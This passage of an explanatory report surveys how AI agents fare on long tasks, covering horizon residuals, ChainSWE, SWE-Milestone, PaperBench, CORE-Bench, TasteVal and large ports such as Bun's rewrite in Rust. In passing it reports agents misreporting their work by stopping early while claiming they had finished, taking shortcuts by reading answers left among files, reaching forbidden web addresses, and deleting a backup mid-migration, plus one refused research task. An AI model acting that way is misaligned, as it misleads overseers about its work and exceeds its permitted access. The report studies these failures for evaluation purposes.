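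In their example, an agent has to make four repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. The product baseline is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, compounding explains the fall from 80% to 41% but not the further fall to 10%. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate, here ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The agent did as badly as if it had succeeded at each repair about 56% of the time. A residual of zero would mean that compounding accounts for the whole decline, and a negative residual would mean that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps by recovering from errors.

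Logarithms also let the researchers divide the residual among the stages. If the four repairs contributed 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, they would start by investigating the third. The cause might still lie earlier, since a bad edit in the first repair may do no visible harm until the third.

Longer tasks can have lower success rates for three reasons, and each needs its own test. They have more steps, which the product baseline accounts for. They may also contain harder steps, so researchers have to compare tasks whose steps are equally difficult when tested separately. And earlier work can make later steps harder by leaving faults in the files or filling the model's input with confusing material. Researchers can test for this by comparing how the agent does on the same step with its own history and with a clean or repaired one.

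The number of steps alone is a poor guide to how much an early mistake can harm later work. Renaming 100 variables takes many steps, but a mistake in one hardly affects the others. Changing how a program stores its data may take only four stages, but each relies on the one before, so a mistake in the first can undermine the rest.

A residual also depends on how the researchers divide the project into stages. Telling an agent that the next stage is to correct the clocks would give away what the pipeline analyst spent most of a day finding out. The separate stages would then look easier than they are in the real project, and the residual would be positive even if earlier work did no damage. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend trying several reasonable divisions and trusting a result only if it keeps the same sign across all of them. None of the nine studies they compared had carried out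 the whole procedure.

### When earlier mistakes make later steps harder

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own mistakes make it less accurate, using a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

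To find out why, they replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a version they had written, in which a chosen proportion of the totals were wrong. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation did some harm. At the same turn and in the same format, accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely continuations of a text. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

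This kind of self-conditioning persisted in larger models but not in models that reason in writing before they answer. The reasoning models also completed far more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect may matter less than it did in 2025. But reasoning does not by itself repair a file that an agent damaged an hour earlier, and in software projects mistakes often remain in the files.

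*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of inherited mistakes on real code. It used 304 bugs from the histories of 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 chains of three to five. The fixes in each chain change some of the same files or functions. In one condition, the agent started each bug with all the earlier ones correctly fixed. In the other, it started with the code left by its own earlier edits and a fresh conversation. Across seven models and three ways of running them, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own.

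The results by position show that the later bugs were no harder in themselves.

| Model and starting state | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct state | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own edits | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correct state | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own edits | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them, the same model had fixed the same bug when it started from a correct version of the code. When they could trace the failure to a particular file, the agent had usually done too little earlier on. In one chain, the proper fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. Its next fix was correct but still failed because it relied on the missing changes. Less often, the agent had done too much. In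 one case it rewrote three unrelated files, and a later fix to two of them failed all eight of its tests. Some of these failures are unfair to the agent, since a later test may require something that no earlier bug report mentioned.

The share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. With 20.0% as the prediction, the horizon residual is only about 0.16 nats. Agents working from their own edits fixed about 22% of third bugs, mostly in chains where they had fixed everything. After an earlier failure, they fixed well under 10% of third bugs. Inherited damage therefore mostly affected chains that already contained a failure. Ordinary compounding accounts for most of the failures here if a project is worthless unless all of it works. The damage matters much more when partial results have value, because one early failure causes most later fixes to fail.

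*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on larger pieces of work. It groups the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent addition or change that alters 27 files on average. An agent gets each milestone after submitting those the milestone depends on, and it keeps working on the same code throughout. Agents scored above 80% when they attempted milestones separately, starting each one from correct code. In a continuous run, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% on separate milestones to 21.1% in a continuous run.

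These scores give partial credit by combining the share of required new tests that the agent made pass with the share of its changes to test results that were improvements. When every test for a milestone must pass, the best agent completed only 13.4% of milestones. Peng and colleagues point out that the gap between 80% and 38% is also not a horizon residual, because nobody has multiplied the separate results along the chains of dependent milestones.

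The two parts of the score diverged as the runs went on. Agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady pace, but they also kept breaking things that had worked before and did not repair the damage fast enough. In Claude Opus 4.6's runs, a growing share of the failures were inherited from earlier milestones. Testing each feature separately would hardly reveal this problem.

### What goes wrong in long runs

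Software tests can show that a run failed without showing what the agent did wrong. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. As tasks got longer, success declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply at a length that differed between settings.

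The failures were sorted into seven types: missing a change in the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, making a false assumption, planning badly, forgetting an earlier constraint, running out of memory, and building on an earlier mistake. One run can show several of these.

- **Lost goals.** An agent told to buy only new products applied the right filter, then after many more pages put a refurbished item in the cart. The instruction was still in the text that the model received.
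- **Poor plans.** While moving a database, an agent deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data, so it could not recover when the transfer failed.
- **Missing or outdated information.** An agent lost its earlier notes about who owned certain files when the conversation grew too long and the software cut off the beginning. Another continued to write database queries for a layout that had since changed.
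- **Unrepaired mistakes.** An agent forgot to exclude deleted records from an intermediate table, and every later analysis that used the table gave inflated results.

Wang and colleagues found that planning and memory failures became more prominent as tasks got longer. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40 runs. Two experts agreed less well, which suggests that the boundaries between the types are blurry. The types describe what a failed run looked like and do not establish its cause. The study doesn't compare success on whole tasks with the rate expected from multiplying the success rates of their steps, so compounding alone could explain some of the sharp drop in success on longer tasks. The charts of success against task length cover GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

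*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn from its mistakes over a much longer period. The agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, beginning with $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns employees and has to meet a growing payroll. About a third of the contracts on offer come from dishonest clients, who pay well but secretly increase the work after the agent accepts. The agent then almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty. It can identify these clients only by noticing whose contracts repeatedly fail, but it sees only the last 20 turns of its history and whatever it has written in a notepad.

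Twelve models played three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, and GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million, but seven models lost money. Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies, and half of the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than if they had chosen at random. Other contracts failed because the agent assigned unsuitable employees or gave the same people too much work at once.

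A model that has a list of clients' failed contracts should easily be able to decide which clients to avoid. But in the simulation, the agent has to write that list itself, so it has to predict in February that it will need the list in June and start writing it then.

### Which remedies work?

Keeping notes was the strongest predictor of success in YC-Bench, but that does not prove that notes helped, since a more capable model may both keep better notes and make better decisions for other reasons. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its scaffold saves the result of each part of a job and shortens long material before passing it on. When the researchers switched this memory off, the agent ran out of space in its context window or lost its earlier results, and could not complete the tasks.

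They also tested two other remedies, using the model GLM-5.2 on 104 everyday jobs such as researching a subject and producing a report. The first divided the job into smaller parts. The second added a final checkpoint, where the model compared the finished work with the original request and repaired any defects.

| Scaffold, all with memory | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
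| Dividing the job | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check and repair | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

The final check raised the average score as much as dividing the job did, and it took only two extra minutes. But it led to repairs on just four of the 104 jobs. Those four would have had to go from near-total failure to near-perfect results to raise the average that much, so some of the gain is probably luck. Zheng and colleagues ran their scaffold with four other models but did not repeat this comparison with them.

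A check helps only if it finds real errors. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information, such as a test result. An agent that only rereads its own work may catch far fewer than the nine errors in ten assumed in the calculation at the start of this section. More time does not guarantee more repairs either. In SWE-Milestone, one scaffold let stuck agents retry for much longer, but their scores did not consistently improve.

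In ChainSWE, agents fixed fewer bugs when their history was compressed. Working from code they had already edited, agents that kept the full record of their work on a bug fixed 40.8% of bugs, averaged over the seven models. When the software replaced older parts of the record with a summary, they fixed 37.6%. When separate helper models read and edited the files, the figure fell to 31.2%, partly because some of the smaller models did much worse with helpers even when they started from correct code. Peng and colleagues cite a similar pattern in another benchmark of very long software projects, where none of the 71 runs with compressed histories succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Those runs may already have been going badly before compression, since an agent that is stuck produces a long history.

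The results of ChainSWE and OneDayAgent are compatible because the two shorten the conversation at different points. ChainSWE began summarizing at 50,000 tokens, although its models could take in between 200,000 and a million. OneDayAgent compresses the conversation only when it has nearly filled the available space. Discarding details is necessary once they no longer fit, but doing so earlier seems to do harm.

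Letting the agent carry its conversation from one bug to the next made almost no overall difference in ChainSWE (36.9% against 36.5%). It helped only GPT-5.5, which rose from 42.2% to 46.8%. A record of earlier work apparently helps only a model that can pick out what matters in it. The record also does not undo the damage to the code.

There is less evidence about training models on long tasks. Such training is difficult partly because a single reward at the end does not show which of the model's many decisions were good. Chen and colleagues report that researchers increasingly reward intermediate steps instead. The clearest measured effect of training comes from Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer at once, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason first, could complete more than 100. However, that training was not specifically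 for long projects.

Training on the wrong kind of work may even make a model worse at long projects. In SWE-Milestone, GPT-5.2 scored 23.3% with OpenAI's scaffold, while GPT-5.2-Codex, the version specialized for programming, scored 13.5%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a model can get better at separate coding tasks without getting better at maintaining a program over time.

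## Can AI systems reproduce or extend published research?

Replicating a published study falls between sitting an exam and running one's own project. The exam question about the hummingbird's tail was written after someone had done the dissections. In a replication the answer is also known in advance, but the candidate has to redo the research to get it, which usually takes days. The instructions are incomplete, because papers leave out many settings and small decisions. Still, a replication omits several hard parts of research, because someone else has already chosen the question, found a method that works and shown that the result was worth having.

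Replication benchmarks test whether an agent can reproduce the results of published studies. Scores depend heavily on how much each benchmark gives the agent to start with.

### Rebuilding 20 papers from scratch

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 papers that were featured as spotlights or talks at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An expert would need at least several days to replicate any of them. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication, so it has to write all the code itself, including a script that runs every experiment. When the agent finishes, the testers run that script on a clean computer to tell real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

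Experts needed tens of hours to mark a single attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues worked with an author of each paper to write a rubric that splits the replication into smaller and smaller parts. The smallest parts are requirements that someone familiar with the paper could check in under 15 minutes, and the 20 papers have 8,316 of them in total. Some cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. Each requirement is marked pass or fail, and weighted averages combine the marks at each level into a single score. For example, if a paper's main experiment counts three times as much as a secondary one, an agent that earns half the marks for the main experiment and all the marks for the secondary one scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 62.5%.

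An agent can earn a respectable score on PaperBench without replicating anything, by writing plausible code for experiments that never produce the right results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that marks only the code, but 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold. Its results on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code score was a weak predictor of how well the replication went. The scripts that agents submitted ran for five and a half minutes on average, which is very short for all the experiments in a machine-learning paper.

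Another language model, o3-mini, does the marking for about $66 per attempt. To test it, Starace and colleagues marked five partial replications by hand. o3-mini matched their marks on 83% of requirements, compared with 48% for random marking. Errors on one requirement in six matter less when a score averages hundreds of requirements, provided that the errors go in both directions, because a consistently lenient marker would inflate every score. Starace and colleagues also note that nobody had yet tested o3-mini's marking on submissions designed to fool it.

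In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. All the models except Claude often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. The researchers then removed the option to stop and prompted the agents to work in small steps. This raised o1 to 24.4% but lowered Claude to 16.1%, so changing the scaffold reversed their order.

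For a human baseline, eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three independent attempts at each. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with complete data, these attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

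The researchers also let o1 run for 36 hours and marked its work at several points. At first it was ahead of the people, who gained few marks in the early hours, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper. But o1 barely improved after the first hour, and after 24 hours the people were ahead. It wrote a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve its submission.

Three papers make a very small sample, and the comparison favors people in one respect. The human score is the best of three attempts, by people assigned to the papers they felt most confident about, while o1's score is an average over three runs. After more than a working week, strong candidates had earned less than half the marks, so an agent would not need a score near 100% to match them.

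Scores from 2026 are hard to compare with these, partly because the full test is expensive. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 per paper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used only a subset of Code-Dev and stopped some agents after an hour. The highest Code-Dev score on Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, is 64.1, from April 2026, for a Claude Sonnet model in a scaffold called HiRAS. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) introduced a scaffold called AiScientist and ran it on the full test. On one of the papers that people had also attempted, AiScientist scored 32.5% at best, while the other systems scored between 15% and 26%. So in spring 2026, the full test could still distinguish between systems, and scores were well below the maximum.

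Future high scores will be harder to trust because the original code for almost all 20 papers is online, and a model trained since 2024 may have memorized it. Starace and colleagues thought this unlikely for the first models, because the papers were so recent. They searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and caught 10 of 646 runs, but this search cannot detect code that a model remembers from training.

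### Making the authors' own code run

An agent has much less to reconstruct when it starts with the original code. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks built from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of three levels, the agent gets a paper's code and data, with only the authors' notes as setup instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The answers are short and easy to mark, as in an exam, but finding them can require a lot of repairs to old programs.

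The best agents initially scored around 20% on CORE-Bench. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%. A week earlier, the same model had scored 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold. Switching to Anthropic's Claude Code raised that to 78%, and corrections to the marking added the other 17 points. The automatic marker had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others that rested on a valid reading of an ambiguous question. One task had become impossible because the paper's data was no longer online.

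Kapoor's team did not know why the scaffold mattered so much. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the original scaffold and only 42% with Claude Code, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, so Claude Code was not better for every model. Newer Claude models may work better with Anthropic's software, or detailed instructions that once helped weak models may now hold strong ones back. In either case, the newer model's score of 42% with the original scaffold had seriously understated what it could do.

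Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then found mistakes that made tasks too easy. In 20 tasks an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from output left among the files. Nadgir and colleagues fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, giving a corrected set of 39. The shortcuts don't explain the high scores, because the best agent solved every task in the corrected set and the next four solved all but one. Two agents also got full marks on 19 tasks drawn mainly from engineering and physics, fields that the original benchmark had not covered.

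The agents were much worse at estimating whether they had succeeded. Five of them repeated the corrected tasks several times and were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. GPT-4o, by contrast, was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam. The agents' confidence depended on how many error messages they had encountered, which had no relation to whether the final answer was right. No agent's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than chance, so it would not help a researcher decide whether to spend another day checking.

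The agents were useful as assistants. In a small randomized experiment with 20 papers, people who worked with an agent reproduced results in less than half the time it took people working without one. The true saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts reached the three-hour limit unfinished.

CORE-Bench is easier than checking an arbitrary paper because it includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and asks for particular results instead of the whole study. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) adds that the papers come from CodeOcean, a site for research code that is already packaged to run. In some fields, more than half of published computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. If an agent's result differs from the one in such a paper, it has to decide whether the mistake is its own or the authors'.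 In CORE-Bench the authors' code always works, so the agent can assume the mistake is its own.

### Antennas, crystals and proteins

Most replication benchmarks cover only machine learning, where experiments are programs and most researchers use similar software. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), one of the most demanding, has 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including antenna design, photonics, chemistry and materials science. In each task, the agent must reproduce one key result from a paper with the simulation software that specialists in that field use. The agent has between four and 72 hours, usually about seven.

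In these fields, an agent's program can run without errors and still simulate the wrong object. To reproduce an antenna's measurements, for example, the agent has to build the right shape, choose how finely to divide it for the calculation, and check that the answer stops changing as the divisions get finer. The testers delete all of the program's output and rerun the program without an internet connection. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then marks the new output against a hidden rubric, with automatic checks for units and tolerances.

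The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the marks on average, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). Claude Fable 5.1's average was within a point of that, and it fully reproduced 12. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction. GPT-6 Astra rarely delivered a result scientists could use, but because the marks include partial credit, its 59% average could suggest that it can do more than half of the work they wanted.

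Most agents could build a model and run it. The median score was 73% on each of those stages but 40% on validation, where the agent has to analyze the output and show that it supports the paper's claim. Even when an agent earned at least 80% on both earlier stages, it fully reproduced the result only 17% of the time. In one task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for running the simulation but 42% for validation. The agents' average score ranged by field from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% in materials science.

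Every task is possible, because an expert completed it in the same software before the agents tried it. Experts spent a little over 1,000 hours building and checking the whole benchmark, including writing the rubrics. That is about ten hours per task, so the reproductions alone must have taken them less than ten hours on average. In November, METR estimated that the best agents had a time horizon of about a work week, so judging by human working time, these tasks would look easy for them. But the experts had an advantage because they knew the software and picked the papers themselves.

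Wu and colleagues published 12 of the tasks and kept the rest hidden so that future models cannot train on them. The papers behind the tasks are public, but the agent receives the paper anyway and earns few marks for knowing the paper's number without a simulation that produces it.

### Do people still catch up when there is more time?

An agent that has replicated a published result can then try to improve on it. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 clearly beat the published result half the time on NatureBench Lite, a set of machine-learning tasks taken from papers in *Nature* journals. A much smaller model trained specifically for machine-learning engineering did equally well. However, the reported rates of 0%, 20% and 50% would fit a set of only ten tasks, so a single lucky result could change them a lot.

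Beating a published score doesn't necessarily involve a new scientific idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave four agents a working reproduction in each of 25 scientific tasks, along with eight powerful processors and 12 hours to improve it. The agents mostly applied general machine-learning techniques and rarely used ideas specific to the science. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of seven smaller challenges, had a similar result, except that in five of them the winning agent led because of a single unusual trick that none of the others found.

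The best-known comparison of people and agents on this sort of work is RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, and on most of them the person or agent can check their score while working. The problems are hard even for specialists, and Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, described them as beyond his own abilities in a talk summarized by AI Engineer. When everyone had two hours, the agents of 2024 scored higher than human experts, but the experts scored higher when everyone had more time. A few months later, PaperBench found the same crossover with o1.

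Agents in those early tests wasted much of their time, and some still do. In *1GC-7RC* (May 2026), most agents used all the time they had, but OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used only about half. *AutoLab* (2026) tested 17 models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and concluded that persistence and awareness of time would be central to future research agents.

The time limit also affects how an agent works. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes runs of one agent with nearly identical instructions but different time limits. The agent's score after a given number of hours varied significantly with the limit it had been told. PaperBench took o1's scores for the early hours from its 36-hour run, which may have understated what o1 could do in a shorter run.

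People and agents can also work the same number of hours at very different costs. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring the crossover in money, as the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. Its first example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Tom Cunningham of METR had argued in April that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that, if so, spending more on an agent soon stops helping. A benchmark published in October provides stronger evidence on what newer models do with a long budget.

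### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure part of what researchers call taste, which includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two skills. Both researchers had worked on PaperBench, where a low score could mean either poor judgment or poor programming. In TasteVal, the candidate describes each experiment in words instead of coding it. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports back. Every candidate gets the same agent, which is not told whether it is working for a person or a model.

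The eight tasks are secret so that models can't learn them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an example that they did not use. The candidate has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from Mandarin with 1.5 billion tokens to Zulu with 12 million. It must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model, which should predict good text equally well in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for comparing other selections. The candidate might then try removing spam or repeating the scarce Zulu text more often. It can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor, within five days of running time.

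Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure is how much computing an expert or model needs to reach a given score. If the expert used 40 hours of computing to reach their final score and the model matched it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. o1 was 0.07 times as efficient.

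As in PaperBench, the comparison favors humans in one respect, because each model's result is an average, here of six runs per task, while the human baseline is the best of at least two attempts. The wide interval comes mainly from having only eight tasks, on which results often differ greatly. Opus 5.5 also refused one of them, though excluding that task for everyone hardly changes its figure. The estimate is also partly indirect. A model gets no extra credit for beating the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models against Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result.

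Newer models make better use of a long run, where o1 had failed. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution. After the first 30 hours of computing, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. On these tasks the best model is now ahead of the best experts even at the full 40 hours, so the RE-Bench crossover has moved beyond 40 hours or disappeared. However, the tasks suit agents because they are easy to score and an agent can see after each experiment whether its solution has improved.

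The advantage is mostly in speed. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results relative to the experts', regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

The agents and experts had equal computing budgets, but the experts' runs cost far more. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, which would cover at most about 75 hours of work at the experts' rate of $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn think that agents could do much better if they spent as much as the experts. When they had Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, but the efficiency gain could have been due to chance.

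The experts still had some better habits. The strongest of them began by running the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. An agent can work this way without much harm when it has a reliable score to check, but in a project without one it could easily build on an improvement that was only noise.

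Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without that score, using altered versions of four tasks. They told the models that a hidden measure existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. No expert attempted the altered versions, so people might have done worse as well. Both models nearly always made their own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

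The models succeeded without inventing much. A language model compared 540 of their final solutions with the existing literature and found none with a genuinely new component. The better runs usually combined known methods or modified one. The experts' solutions contained nothing new either, so the lack of invention may be due to the tasks and the budget as much as to the models.

TasteVal does not require choosing a problem or coordinating with other people or agents. Its experiments run one at a time on a single processor, while AI companies run many at once on far more hardware. Problem choice is especially hard to test because experts often disagree about it. Anthropic built 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, with the better proposal in each pair labeled, and estimates that experienced researchers would agree with the labels only 77% of the time.

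In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals from them. Rather than ask for opinions, they compared the proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind in the concrete approaches they proposed. The comparison measures how well models anticipate researchers, which may not be the same as having good ideas, because a proposal could differ from everything published that year and still be good.

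## Does success depend on a machine being able to check the result?

The largest projects that people finished with AI in 2026 were ones where a program could check much of the result, such as translated software or a formal proof. By contrast, no program can tell whether a research proposal is good.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, which leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and Bun suffered from persistent memory errors. In another language, Rust, the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects many such errors. In May 2026 Sumner moved all of Bun, about 535,000 lines of Zig, to Rust in 11 days, supervising Claude alone. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic,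 which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025, and that much of the work used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. The bill for the model came to $165,000, according to Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, in four groups of 16, and that they translated the whole program in about two days. Before each change was saved, two adversarial reviews checked it for faults. None of the translated code compiled at first, so Claude worked through the program one unit at a time and fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in 12 hours. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, which reconstructs the work from the saved changes, counts 96 units. One background program kept running the compiler, and the copies of Claude read the error messages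 from a shared file.

Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so the port also relied on Bun's existing tests. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objected that if the tests were good enough to validate a million lines of Rust that no person had reviewed, they should have caught the bugs in the old version, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒*. His argument has some force, because passing the old tests shows only that the new program behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. But the compiler separately checks for the memory errors that the tests had missed.

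The Rust version was also tested in real use. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026).

Releasing the new version to everyone else took much longer than writing it. According to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Sumner had announced a stable release for 7 July, but on 17 August he was still promising it for the next day. The delay doesn't prove that the port was faulty, because the team was also adding fixes for thousands of other issues. Agents were also proposing changes far faster than anyone was deciding which to accept. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July.

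GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that this took about three and a half months and $120,000 of AI use. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. As with Bun, the new version had to match the behavior of the old one.

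### A proof that nobody had to copy

Unlike a port, which has a working original, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known proof to copy. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach most of the way, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

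The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it as correct the next day and that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines within a week. People still have to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short, and they don't have to judge the argument itself.

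Finding this proof took a great deal of invention, so agents with a reliable check can do more than copy. Like the two ports, the proof had a target that stayed fixed from the first day and software that could reject a wrong step soon after an agent took it. The pipeline analyst's target, however, changed when she discovered the clock fault, and she had no warning for two days that her cleaned copy was bad.

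Cotra lists other projects with unusually precise specifications that agents had completed by February 2026, including a web browser, a C compiler and the port of a very large game. The results were imperfect, but the projects would have taken one person weeks or months, much longer than the agents' measured time horizons at the time. A reviewer of the time-horizon paper by Kwa and colleagues similarly thinks the most important question about a month-long programming task is whether it has a test oracle, a dependable way to tell right output from wrong.

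However, these projects are all showcases. Companies publicize the projects that worked, and Anthropic and GitHub both sell the tools they used. To find out how often such projects succeed, someone has to choose the tasks in advance and count the failures.

### Rebuilding programs without the source code

In *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and see tests that demonstrate the intended behavior, according to a post by Epoch AI that Backlist (2026) reproduces. It has no internet access or human help. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on hidden tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the tests it has seen.

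The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. One of them, the biology toolkit gotree, has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the strict rule this counts as a failure, though most users would never notice the error, and Epoch AI describes the result as near-perfect. Automatic scoring can therefore be too harsh as well as too generous.

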